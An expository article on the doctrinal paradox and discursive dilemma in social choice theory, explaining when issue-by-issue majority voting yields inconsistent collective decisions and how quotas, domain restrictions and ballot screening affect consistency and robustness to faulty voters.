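# Issue-by-issue majority voting with unreliable voters: how and when collective decisions become inconsistent

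## The problem of voting separately on linked questions

A group that votes yes or no on several linked questions, and adopts the majority answer to each, can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Legal scholars named this problem the doctrinal paradox, and many philosophers and economists call it the discursive dilemma. The problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how individual opinions and preferences combine into collective decisions. It can arise in any body that has to agree on the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself, such as a court, a tenure committee or a legislature.

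The standard example is a civil suit before three judges. A plaintiff alleges breach of contract, and the court faces three questions. Was there a valid contract (P)? Did the defendant's behaviour breach it (Q)? Is the defendant liable (R)? By law, R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, has the judges answer as follows:

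| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: valid contract | yes | yes | no | yes (2 to 1) |
| Q: breach | yes | no | yes | yes (2 to 1) |
| R: liable | yes | no | no | no (2 to 1) |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his or her own view of the facts. But if the court takes a majority vote on each question, it contradicts the law by finding that a valid contract existed, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

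Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, points out that the case is simpler than actual American contract law, and that the legal scholars who made it famous invented it because the real cases they had examined were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical. The same problem can arise outside the law. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, describes a university committee that may grant tenure only for excellence in both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is excellent only in teaching, another only in research, and the third in both. A majority therefore finds her excellent in teaching and a majority finds her excellent in research, but a majority would refuse her tenure because only one member thinks she meets both requirements.

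### When two majorities miss each other

An *issue* is a yes/no question put to the group, and a *ballot* is one voter's answers to all the issues. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and list the answers in the order P, Q, R, the three judges' ballots are (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). A *constraint* is a logical link between issues that makes some combinations of answers impossible. The contract rule allows four of the eight possible ballots, the judges' three and (0,0,0). A ballot or a collective decision is *consistent* if it satisfies the constraint.

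*Issue-by-issue majority* gives each issue the answer chosen by more than half the voters, regardless of their answers on the other issues. If these answers together violate the constraint, the outcome is a *collective inconsistency*. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives a general definition of paradox as a case in which every ballot satisfies the constraint but the outcome does not.

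The contract case is an instance of the *conjunction problem*, in which there are two or more premises and a conclusion that is true exactly when all the premises are. For two premises List states exactly when things go wrong. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the numbers of voters who cast (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), and let *n* be the total. Issue-by-issue majority produces an inconsistency if and only if

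*a* + *b* > *n*/2, *a* + *c* > *n*/2, and *a* < *n*/2.

The first sum counts everyone who accepts P and the second everyone who accepts Q. The number *a* counts those who accept both, and since all the ballots are consistent, it is also the vote for R. So the inconsistency consists of a majority for each premise and less than half the group for the two together. (If a vote is tied, List allows the group to break the tie in whichever way keeps the decision consistent.)

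If all ballots are consistent, everyone who accepts R also accepts P and Q, so whenever a majority accepts R, both premises pass too. The only inconsistent decision a conjunction problem with two premises can then produce is (1,1,0), where both premises pass but R fails.

Each premise can have majority support without a majority supporting both, because the voters who accept P need not be the voters who accept Q. As Pettit (2001) notes in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the overlap between the two majorities may be a minority of the whole group. In the court, judges 1 and 2 accept P, judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and only judge 1 accepts both. Two majorities of the same group must share at least one member, but they need not share more than one. If one member of a 101-person group votes (1,1,1), fifty vote (1,0,0) and fifty vote (0,1,0), both premises pass by 51 to 50, but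 the conclusion that follows from them fails by 100 to 1.

Adding the first two inequalities shows that *a* must be larger than *d*. The voters who accept both premises must outnumber those who reject both, but still make up less than half the group. With three voters, only the distribution of ballots in the contract case meets all the conditions.

With a third premise, each premise can win a majority even though no voter accepts all three. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two to one, which commits the group to the sacrifice,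 but all three employees vote against it.

The same inconsistency can arise when the premises are linked by "or" instead of "and". Pettit's example is a firm whose staff will accept a clocking-in system if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share. One employee believes the first, another believes the second, and a third believes neither. The staff therefore reject each reason by two votes to one but accept the system by two votes to one. List and Pettit explain that rejecting "P or Q" amounts to accepting both "not P" and "not Q", so the disjunctive case is the conjunctive one with yes and no exchanged.

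### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

The modern discussion began with *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986), which criticizes theories of judging for concentrating on the solitary judge, although appeal courts almost always sit in panels. It describes a convicted defendant who appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and a badly selected jury. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three would reverse the conviction, but each ground loses two to one, so voting on the grounds separately upholds it. The article calls this a "paradoxical outcome".

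Accounts of the origin differ in detail. List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009) traces the contract case to the 1986 article and the name "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone. Mongin agrees about the name but holds that 1986 is the wrong reference for the paradox, which became central only in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993), with the contract case as its illustration. However, the criminal appeal has the same structure as Pettit's clocking-in example, so the phenomenon was already present in 1986.

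In their 1986 article, Kornhauser and Sager argue that a court will be consistent as long as each of its judges is. By this they mean that the court will decide the same case the same way if it comes up again. Readers who know the later literature may mistake this for a denial of the paradox, which concerns whether a court's decisions on several issues together satisfy a constraint. A court can decide repeated cases the same way and still contradict itself in every judgment.

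List reports that Vacca had already given a similar example in 1921, which scholars noticed only in 2009. In 1952 the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud treated the problem as one of general logic. He observed that any logical relation between several questions amounts to a list of possible and impossible arrangements of answers, and concluded that "the rule of the majority may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement" (translation from Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010, *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*).

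Pettit introduced the newer name, "discursive dilemma", in 2001. He preferred "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, even without legal doctrine. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group must choose between two options that both have drawbacks, which is awkward but not strictly paradoxical. A year later, List and Pettit modeled the problem formally and proved a first impossibility theorem, which extends the problem beyond majority voting to a wider class of rules.

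Many writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably. Mongin reasonably objects to this. For Kornhauser and Sager, the doctrinal paradox is a clash between two procedures. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but the plaintiff wins if they vote on the two premises and the law determines the conclusion from those votes (premise-based voting). A table in Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* (2004) therefore lists the court's view of liability as both yes and no.

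The discursive dilemma, in contrast, is a contradiction within a single set of collective answers, and finding it doesn't require sorting the issues into premises and conclusions. List and Pettit's version also treats the legal doctrine as a fourth proposition, "R if and only if P and Q", on which the judges vote as they do on the others. All three judges accept the doctrine, and the court as a whole accepts P and Q but rejects R.

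Mongin doubts that this describes a court accurately. The doctrine may be a rule or a command, which a judge does not affirm as true, and it is not obvious that a court should decide on its doctrine by the same vote as on the facts. Whether the court votes on the doctrine or fixes it in advance makes no difference to the arithmetic if every judge accepts it. But a judge who thinks the law requires more than a valid contract and a breach can consistently answer yes to both of those questions and no to liability. Fixing the doctrine in advance rules out that opinion.

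### The same three ballots in other settings

List gives an example in which ordinary logic links the questions, without any outside doctrine. A government votes on whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can afford one, and whether it should spend more on health care. The three ballots from the contract case are each consistent here too, and they again produce yes, yes and no.

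The oldest instance is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank three alternatives, A, B and C, and the group compares them two at a time by majority. Grandi rewrites each comparison as an issue, with P standing for "A is better than B", Q for "B is better than C" and R for "A is better than C". A voter who ranks them A, B, C casts (1,1,1). The ranking C, A, B gives (1,0,0), and B, C, A gives (0,1,0). The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the collective preference is a cycle. The table of votes is the same as in the contract case. This reading is close to Condorcet's own. Mongin notes that Condorcet treated a preference as the acceptance or rejection of propositions, and described those the majority had chosen as an "inconsistent system".

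Camps and colleagues add a case about classification. Three people sort three items into groups, and the issues are whether the first and second items belong together, whether the second and third do, and whether the first and third do. One person puts all three items together, another pairs only the first two, and another pairs only the last two. These are the same ballots once more:

| Setting | P | Q | R | What (1,1,0) would mean |
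|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract case | valid contract | breach | liable | a breach of a valid contract without liability |
| Budget | a deficit is affordable | if affordable, spend more on health | spend more on health | refusing what the accepted premises imply |
| Ranking | A better than B | B better than C | A better than C | a cycle |
| Sorting | items 1 and 2 together | items 2 and 3 together | items 1 and 3 together | item 2 shares a group with two items that are apart |

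The constraints in the table differ. The contract rule excludes four of the eight possible ballots, while a ranking excludes only (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), the cycle in the opposite direction. Majority voting on rankings can produce either of these excluded results, whereas on a conjunction with two premises it can fail in only one way. All four settings exclude (1,1,0) but permit the three ballots that produce it by majority vote.

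Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, looks similar but can occur without any logical link between the issues. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three independent issues. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the ballots are (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,1) and (1,1,1). Yes wins every issue by three to two. But the first three voters, a majority, disagree with the result on two issues out of three, so (0,0,0) would beat (1,1,1) in a final vote between the two. The majority has good reason to be unhappy, but the result is still logically consistent because independent issues allow every combination of answers.

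The questions become linked if the group also votes on the package. Grandi adds such a vote in the closely related Ostrogorski's paradox, in which voters back whichever of two parties agrees with them on most issues. Support for the first party becomes a fourth issue, with the constraint that voters support that party exactly when they agree with it on at least two of the other three. In Grandi's strict version, the same five voters cast the ballots (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and two of (1,1,1,1). The majority result is (1,1,1,0), which violates the constraint. Whether a disappointing result counts as inconsistent therefore depends on which questions are on the ballot.

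### Unreliable voters, and two ways to fail

In many settings the issues have correct answers, and some voters get them wrong. Kornhauser and Sager use this to distinguish judgments from preferences. Children who vote between the cinema and miniature golf are expressing preferences, and none of them is mistaken. Racing stewards who vote on whether one jockey cut off another are judging a question with a correct answer, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A voter's *competence*, the probability that he or she answers a given issue correctly, is meaningful only for judgments.

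If the questions have correct answers, a collective decision can fail by being inconsistent or by being consistent but false. Kornhauser and Sager make a similar distinction for bodies of law, which are consistent if they rest on premises that do not contradict one another, and sound only if those premises are also correct. Because the correct answers satisfy the constraint, an inconsistent decision must contain at least one error, and anyone can see this without knowing the correct answers. The inconsistency does not show where the error is. If the court decides (1,1,0), it may be wrong about liability, about the breach, about the contract, or about both premises. A consistent decision may be wrong on every question, and checking its consistency would not reveal this.

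Voters can be unreliable for different reasons. An *error-prone voter* tries to answer correctly but sometimes errs at random. Suppose that the contract was valid and the defendant did breach it, so that (1,1,1) is correct. Judges 2 and 3 have each made one mistake about a premise and reasoned correctly from it. Because their mistakes fall on different premises, the other judges outvote each of them, and the court gets both premises right. But each mistake also led a judge to vote against liability, so the court gets liability wrong by two votes to one. List's model covers error-prone voters. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of judging a premise correctly, and that mistakes by different voters, or by one voter on different premises, are independent.

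The errors of a *biased voter* lean towards one answer. Suppose judges 2 and 3 both lean towards finding no breach. They make as many mistakes about the premises as before, but now both mistakes concern Q. The ballots are (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (1,0,0), and the court decides (1,0,0). This decision is consistent but wrong on two issues, whereas the earlier, inconsistent decision was wrong on only one. Consistency is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and making a group's decisions more consistent may make them less accurate.

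A *faulty voter* may cast any ballot, including a careless, hostile or self-contradictory one. If two honest judges vote (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) and a faulty one votes (1,1,0), the majority on every question matches the faulty ballot, so the court adopts its contradiction. Rejecting inconsistent ballots would prevent this case, but not one in which a faulty judge votes (0,1,0) and the other two vote (1,1,1) and (1,0,0). The faulty ballot is then consistent, but the three ballots together form the same pattern as in the contract case.

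List doesn't claim that real people always cast consistent ballots, but considers only consistent ones because this restriction makes collective inconsistency less likely. If the problem still appears, there is a stronger case for taking it seriously.

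## When majority voting is certain to be consistent

Some constraints never lead to a collective inconsistency, whatever the voters think, while others allow one in almost any group. This depends on the size of the smallest contradictions the constraint creates. For now, we assume that every voter casts a consistent ballot and that the number of voters is odd, so no issue ends in a tie.

### The smallest contradictions

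A *minimal inconsistent set* is a set of answers that cannot all be true, but that become compatible if any one of them is removed. In the contract case, "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set. If we remove "breach", for example, the other two are compatible, because a defendant who kept a valid contract is not liable. The answers "no valid contract", "breach" and "liable" are also inconsistent, but the set is not minimal because "no valid contract" and "liable" are already incompatible.

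Any inconsistent decision contains at least one minimal inconsistent set, which we can find by deleting answers as long as the rest remain contradictory. The minimal sets therefore cover every way a decision can violate the constraint. The table lists them for three constraints, where "P" means a yes to P and "not P" means a no. It omits trivial pairs such as P and not P.

| Constraint | Minimal inconsistent sets | Size of the largest |
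|---|---|---|
| P implies Q | {P, not Q} | 2 |
| R holds exactly when P and Q both do | {P, Q, not R}, {not P, R}, {not Q, R} | 3 |
| Ranking of A, B and C (P: A better than B; Q: B better than C; R: A better than C) | {P, Q, not R}, {not P, not Q, R} | 3 |

In the first row, everyone takes the implication for granted. If the group votes on the implication too, as the government does in the budget example, the answers "P", "P implies Q" and "not Q" form a minimal inconsistent set with three members. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) lists two more such sets, which pair the denial of the implication with either "not P" or "Q". The size of the largest minimal inconsistent set thus depends on which propositions the group votes on as well as on how they are logically linked.

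Minimal inconsistent sets can be much larger. A conjunction problem with nine premises has one with ten answers, yes to every premise and no to the conclusion. For rankings, *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that the minimal inconsistent sets are exactly the preference cycles, so with ten alternatives the largest set also has ten members.

### Two majorities always share a voter

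Issue-by-issue majority voting gives a consistent result for every combination of consistent ballots if and only if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved this in 2007, and Endriss (2016) gives a short proof of both directions in *Judgment Aggregation*.

If every voter is consistent and a constraint's minimal inconsistent sets all have at most two members, the majority answers are always consistent. Suppose they contradicted one another. They would then contain a minimal inconsistent set of one or two answers. It could not be a single answer, because no consistent voter gives an answer that is impossible by itself. If it were two answers, more than half the voters would have given each, so at least one voter would have given both, and that voter's ballot would be inconsistent.

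This argument fails with three answers, because three majorities need not have a member in common. Take any minimal inconsistent set with three or more members and pick three of its answers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Since the set is minimal, some consistent ballot contains every member except *x*. That ballot must give the opposite answer to *x*, or it would contain the whole set. Let the first voter cast this ballot, and let the second and third voters cast the corresponding ballots for *y* and *z*. Two of the three voters then support each of *x*, *y* and *z*, and all three support any other members of the set, so the majority adopts the whole inconsistent set. In a larger group, three camps of nearly equal size can produce the same result by casting these ballots, because no camp is big enough to defeat the answer it opposes.

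This recipe turns {P, Q, not R} into the three judges' ballots, (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). It turns the other set for rankings, {not P, not Q, R}, into (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,0), which represent the rankings A > C > B, B > A > C and C > B > A. A majority then prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A, which is Condorcet's cycle in the opposite direction.

With an even number of voters, the first half of the proof still holds if the group leaves tied issues unanswered, but the second half has exceptions for very small groups, which Dietrich and List identify. Two voters can never produce an inconsistency, because an answer needs both their votes. Four voters cannot adopt a minimal inconsistent set of three answers, because each answer would need three votes, nine in all, and a consistent voter can vote for at most two of the three, which makes eight. They can adopt a minimal inconsistent set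 of four answers if each voter opposes a different one.

If the group breaks ties by a fixed rule instead, the outcome can violate even an otherwise harmless constraint. For example, suppose a council of two is allowed to fund at most one of two projects, and each member favours a different one. Both votes are tied, so if ties count as yes, the council funds both. Grandi shows that counting ties as no is safe for constraints of the form "not both", but that ties must count as yes for constraints of the form "at least one".

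### Three ballots are enough for a check

We can also state this condition in terms of how the constraint is written. A *literal* is an issue or its negation, and a *clause* is a series of literals joined by "or". Forbidding the set {P, Q, not R} means requiring the clause "not P, or not Q, or R". Grandi proves that every constraint is equivalent to the clauses obtained in this way from its minimal inconsistent sets. Majority voting is therefore safe exactly when the constraint can be written using only clauses of at most two literals, so no constraint on only two issues can cause an inconsistency.

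The contract rule turns into three clauses:

- P or not R
- Q or not R
- not P, or not Q, or R

The first two clauses make a valid contract and a breach necessary for liability, and the last, the only one with three literals, makes them sufficient. So if the law required both findings for liability but let judges excuse a defendant for other reasons, a court could vote question by question without risk of contradicting itself. The risk would disappear because this more permissive law accepts (1,1,0) as a verdict.

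A constraint can also be checked without writing any clauses, by working out the majority answer on each issue for every choice of three permitted ballots. If the result is always a permitted ballot, the set of permitted ballots is *closed under three-voter majority*. Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos (2016), in *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue*, point out that for yes/no issues this happens exactly when the set is "bijunctive", the computer scientist Thomas Schaefer's term for sets that two-literal clauses can describe. If three voters cannot produce an inconsistency, neither can 101, because the construction above turns any minimal inconsistent set of three or more answers into a failure with only three voters.

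The contract rule permits four ballots, so there are four ways to choose three different ones. Only the judges' combination produces an inconsistent majority. Ranking three alternatives permits six ballots, which give twenty combinations of three. Two of these produce an inconsistent majority, one for each cycle.

*The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2011) calls a set of ballots that passes this test a "median space". One ballot lies *between* two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. The majority of three ballots lies between every two of them, just as the median of three numbers does. Their simplest example is a line. Suppose 20% of the population want no inheritance tax, 35% want a rate of 10%, and 45% want a rate of 50%. The group votes on whether the rate should be at least 10% and whether it should be at least 50%. The only constraint is that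 a yes to the second question requires a yes to the first, which can be written as one clause of two literals. The first proposal passes with 80% and the second fails with 45%, so the outcome is a rate of 10%. This is the median opinion, although more people want 50% than any other rate.

Questions about how much, how long or how many often have this form, but few other linked questions do. Endriss reasonably describes the safe cases as "highly simplistic", since they exclude even a group that votes on two independent reasons and on the conclusion those reasons jointly establish. He adds that it can be very hard to tell whether a case is safe. If the issues are arbitrary logical formulas, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. The difficulty is in working out which ballots the formulas permit. Once we have a list of them, checking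 every combination of three is straightforward.

### Raising the quota

A group whose constraint fails the test can still guarantee consistency by requiring more than a simple majority. A *quota* is the share of voters that an answer's support must exceed for the group to accept it. If the largest minimal inconsistent set has *k* members, a quota of (*k* − 1)/*k* for every answer, whether yes or no, is enough.

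To see why, suppose the group accepted all *k* answers in such a set. Each answer would have the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters, so fewer than 1/*k* of them would oppose it. Even if nobody opposed more than one answer, the opponents of all *k* answers together would be less than the whole group. At least one voter would therefore oppose none of the answers, and that voter's ballot would contain the whole contradiction. Smaller sets have fewer answers to oppose, so the same quota covers them too. For *k* = 2 the quota is one half, and we are back at the result for majority voting. (A group that expects some faulty ballots needs a higher quota, because the proof relies on every voter being consistent.)

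Dietrich and List prove that no lower quota guarantees consistency in general. For the contract rule, *k* is 3, so an answer needs the support of more than two thirds of the voters. Endriss calculates that in a group of 30, the lowest threshold that guarantees consistency is 21 votes. A threshold of 20 fails if ten voters cast each of the judges' three ballots. There are then 20 votes for P, 20 for Q and 20 against R, so all three answers are accepted even though they are inconsistent together.

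With a threshold of 21 votes, the group accepts none of them. It also doesn't accept the opposite answers, which have ten votes each. The group avoids the contradiction but answers none of its three questions.

The group can also accept some answers without accepting what follows from them. Suppose 12 of the 30 voters cast (1,1,1), nine cast (1,0,0) and nine cast (0,1,0). P and Q pass with 21 votes each. R has only 12 votes in favour and 18 against, so it remains undecided, although by law it follows from P and Q. According to Dietrich and List, if some minimal inconsistent set has three or more members, no uniform quota short of unanimity can remove this problem.

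The required quota rises with the number of linked issues. The three employees who voted on a safety device had three premises and a conclusion, so *k* is 4 and the quota is three quarters. With nine premises, it is nine tenths. For a ranking of *k* alternatives, the quota is again (*k* − 1)/*k*. John Craven published this result in 1971, and John Ferejohn and David Grether did in 1974, long before the general version.

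The group can also set different thresholds for different answers. Consistency is then certain exactly when, for each minimal inconsistent set of size *s*, the thresholds for its members add up to more than *n*(*s* − 1) votes. In the contract case, the thresholds for "P", "Q" and "not R" must add up to more than 2*n*, so the group can lower one of them if it raises another.

This freedom is of little use to a group that needs an answer to every question. The thresholds for yes and no on each issue must then add up to *n* + 1, so that exactly one of the two always passes. For the contract rule, this only works if a yes on each of the three questions requires unanimity and a no requires a single vote. One sceptical judge could then block any finding in the plaintiff's favour. Dietrich and List describe an odder case, in which a government votes on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction,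 whether to take action against it, and whether the first implies the second. Under the only thresholds that always give complete and consistent answers, every member must agree before the government accepts that the weapons exist, but one vote is enough for it to decide to act. Impossibility theorems show that other issue-by-issue rules have similar problems.

### When voters line up

So far, the guarantee of consistency has had to hold for every possible combination of ballots. But if the members' opinions follow some pattern, the combinations that lead to inconsistency may never occur. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, was the first to identify a pattern that makes majority voting consistent whatever the constraint.

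Opinions satisfy *unidimensional alignment* if we can line the voters up so that, on each issue, everyone who answers yes stands to one side of everyone who answers no. The order of the voters must be the same for all issues, but the point where yes gives way to no can differ, and so can the side on which the yes votes stand. In List's example, five voters also vote on the legal rule itself:

| | 1st voter | 2nd voter | 3rd voter | 4th voter | 5th voter | Majority |
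|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Q | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| R | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| R exactly when P and Q | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The majority result is the same as the third voter's ballot. In any aligned group with an odd number of voters, the majority result matches the middle voter's ballot, because the people who agree with the middle voter on an issue include everyone to that voter's left or everyone to the right. Each side contains half of the remaining voters, so either side plus the middle voter makes (*n* + 1)/2 voters, which is a majority. This holds for every issue, so the whole majority decision is the middle voter's ballot, and it is consistent because that ballot is consistent.

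With an even number of voters, two are in the middle, and the majority adopts the answers they share. Where they disagree, the vote is tied. The group can keep its decisions consistent by always breaking ties in favor of the same middle voter.

The three judges in the contract case cannot line up in this way. Judge 1 disagrees with both others on liability, judge 2 on breach and judge 3 on the contract. A judge who disagrees with both others on a question has to stand at an end of the line, so the line would need three ends instead of two.

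List compares alignment to single-peakedness, the condition behind the economist Duncan Black's median voter theorem of 1948. The voters can disagree on the answers as long as they agree on a dimension that explains their disagreement. For example, judges might range from most liberal to most conservative, with a threshold on each question between those who answer yes and those who answer no.

This describes what would produce alignment, but it isn't evidence that real courts or committees have it. Endriss doubts that conditions of this kind have the intuitive appeal of single-peakedness, and his doubt seems fair for the conjunction problem. A single ideological scale may explain why some judges are readier than others to find for plaintiffs, but it explains less well why one judge doubts that there was a contract and another doubts that it was breached.

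Alignment of opinions also strengthens the case for majority voting. List proved that when opinions align, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, decides every issue in the same way from the votes on that issue alone, and always gives a consistent result that includes everything it implies and leaves an issue undecided only when the vote is tied. Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for a much larger class of restricted domains (limited ranges of possible opinions).

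### Weaker conditions on opinions

Alignment is stricter than consistency requires. Dietrich and List first weaken it for voters who leave some issues unanswered. Under *unidimensional orderedness*, the supporters of each answer must form an unbroken block in the line, but the block need not reach either end. In their example, people on a political spectrum consider whether defence spending should rise if growth in government expenditure is acceptable. People in the middle accept this conditional, while people at both ends do not. Any answer with majority support still has the middle voter among its supporters, because a block of more than half the line must include the middle. The majority decision is therefore part of the middle voter's ballot.

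We can also line up the answers instead of the voters. A group is *single-plateaued* if all the possible answers can be ordered so that each voter accepts an unbroken run of them. Dietrich and List arrange answers about carbon emissions and hurricanes from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. A pessimist accepts a run near one end, and more hopeful people accept runs further along. The majority decision is consistent in such a group. Its first and last answers in the order each have a majority, so some voter accepts both, and therefore everything between them. The whole decision is then part of that voter's consistent ballot.

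In a *single-canyoned* group, by contrast, the answers that each voter does not accept form an unbroken run. For example, an extremist might accept the gloomiest and the most cheerful claims but nothing in the middle. This is a special case of the previous condition, because cutting the order of answers in half and swapping the halves joins the accepted answers at the two ends into a single run.

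If every voter answers every issue, however, these conditions are all equivalent to alignment. They help only groups whose members abstain on some questions.

A more useful relaxation lets the order vary. It is enough for the voters to line up separately on the issues in each minimal inconsistent set, because a decision that contains none of these sets is consistent. For example, judges hearing two unrelated contract suits could line up in one order on the first suit and in another on the second. Dietrich and List mention people who are left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones.

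The most general of their conditions does not require a line. Opinions satisfy *value restriction* if every minimal inconsistent set contains two answers that no voter gives together. The proof uses the overlap argument again. If the majority adopted the whole set, it would adopt those two answers, and because any two majorities share a voter, at least one voter would have given both. Consistent voters automatically satisfy the condition for minimal inconsistent sets with only two members, so these sets cannot make the majority inconsistent.

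In the budget example, suppose every minister accepts the conditional "if we can afford a deficit, we should spend more on health care". A consistent minister then cannot accept both "we can afford a deficit" and "we should not spend more on health care", so the government cannot contradict itself.

For the contract rule, value restriction holds whenever at least one of the judges' three ballots is missing from the group. This is because, in the set {P, Q, not R}, only a voter who casts (1,1,1) accepts both P and Q, only (1,0,0) accepts both P and "not R", and only (0,1,0) accepts both Q and "not R". For example, if every judge who saw no valid contract also found no breach, nobody would cast (0,1,0), and the court's majority decisions would be consistent however many judges cast each of the other ballots.

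For rankings, Dietrich and List show that value restriction is equivalent to a condition Amartya Sen published in 1966. Among any three alternatives, there must be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. For example, if no voter ranks A first, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B are both missing, and each of the two possible cycles requires one of them.

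The permitted ballots normally have to be set before anyone votes. If they are the same for everyone, value restriction is the most general condition available, in the sense that it holds for every list of ballots that guarantees complete and consistent majority decisions and would lose that guarantee if any ballot were added. The constraint on ballots may also differ from the constraint on the decision, and Endriss (2018) characterizes the pairs of constraints for which majority voting still always gives a feasible result.

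Even value restriction is stronger than necessary for a particular vote to be consistent. Suppose three of five judges cast (1,1,1), one casts (1,0,0) and one casts (0,1,0). All three of the dangerous ballots are present, but the court decides (1,1,1), which is consistent. The majority decision is consistent exactly when every minimal inconsistent set contains at least one answer without majority support. Dietrich and List note that this condition depends on how many people hold each combination of views, whereas the others depend only on which combinations occur.

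## How many faulty voters a majority vote can withstand

The guarantees so far assume that every voter casts a consistent ballot. A single faulty voter, whose ballot may be anything, is sometimes enough to make a group's decisions inconsistent. The limits in this section are worst-case and involve no probabilities. They hold even if the faulty voters know every other ballot in advance and coordinate their own.

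### Inconsistent ballots

If faulty voters can cast inconsistent ballots, the majority can violate even a safe constraint such as "P implies Q". Suppose one voter answers yes to both P and Q, another answers no to both, and a faulty voter answers yes to P and no to Q. P then passes and Q fails, each by two to one, which is the only combination the constraint forbids.

The earlier proof relied on two majorities always sharing a voter, and here the shared voter is the faulty one. A larger group is no safer. If 50 of 101 voters cast (1,1), 50 cast (0,0) and one casts (1,0), the outcome is again (1,0), by 51 to 50 on each issue. One faulty voter can cause the same problem with any two answers that are possible separately but not together, by giving both when the other voters split evenly between them.

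A group can prevent this by checking ballots on receipt and rejecting any that violate the constraint. If the constraint is safe, the majority outcome will then be consistent, regardless of who cast the remaining ballots or why. A faulty voter whose ballot passes the check can still help a false answer win, but cannot cause a contradiction.

Rejecting a ballot may leave an even number of ballots and create ties, as in both examples. One remedy is to choose a consistent ballot in advance and use its answers on any tied issue. This has the same effect as adding one more consistent voter, which makes the number odd again.

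In *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, Endriss (2018) separates the constraint on ballots from the constraint on the decision, and proves that majority voting always produces an acceptable decision exactly when two conditions hold. First, every permitted ballot must also be acceptable as a decision, since all the voters might cast the same one. Second, if the decision constraint requires a clause of three or more literals but does not require any shorter part of it, the ballot constraint must guarantee a clause of at most two literals that implies the longer one.

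In principle, stricter screening could therefore make even the contract rule safe. The clause that causes trouble is "not P, or not Q, or R". If the court also rejected every (1,0,0) ballot, all the remaining ballots would satisfy "not P, or R", which implies the longer clause. But a judge who finds a valid contract and no breach would cast a (1,0,0) ballot, and a court can hardly refuse to count that opinion.

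### Consistent ballots that cause a contradiction

With ordinary screening, the conjunction problem remains. Suppose that four of five judges have cast two ballots of (1,1,1), one of (1,0,0) and one of (0,1,0). The fifth judge may be faulty but has to cast a consistent ballot:

| Fifth ballot | P | Q | R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 | (1,1,1), consistent |
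| (1,0,0) | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | (1,1,0), inconsistent |
| (0,1,0) | 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 3 | (1,1,0), inconsistent |
| (0,0,0) | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | (1,1,0), inconsistent |

Three of the four ballots that pass the check lead to a contradiction. The court also could not tell from the ballot (0,0,0) that the fifth judge was faulty, because an honest judge who saw neither a contract nor a breach would vote the same way.

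### The margin test

Before the fifth judge votes, the others are divided three to one on P, three to one on Q, and two to two on R. The fifth judge can therefore change only the result on R. More generally, *b* faulty voters cannot change an issue on which the other voters' lead exceeds *b*. The lead is the difference between the yes and no votes, and each faulty voter can reduce it by at most one. If the lead is smaller than *b*, the faulty voters can decide the issue by voting together. (It cannot equal *b* when the total number of voters is odd.)

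In practice a group sees only the final count and doesn't know which ballots are faulty. If up to *b* voters may be faulty and the winning answer leads by more than *b*, then most of the other voters chose it. If it leads by more than 2*b*, it would have won however the faulty voters had voted, since switching one vote changes the lead by two. With 101 voters, of whom up to five may be faulty, a result of 54 to 47 meets only the first condition, while 56 to 45 meets both.

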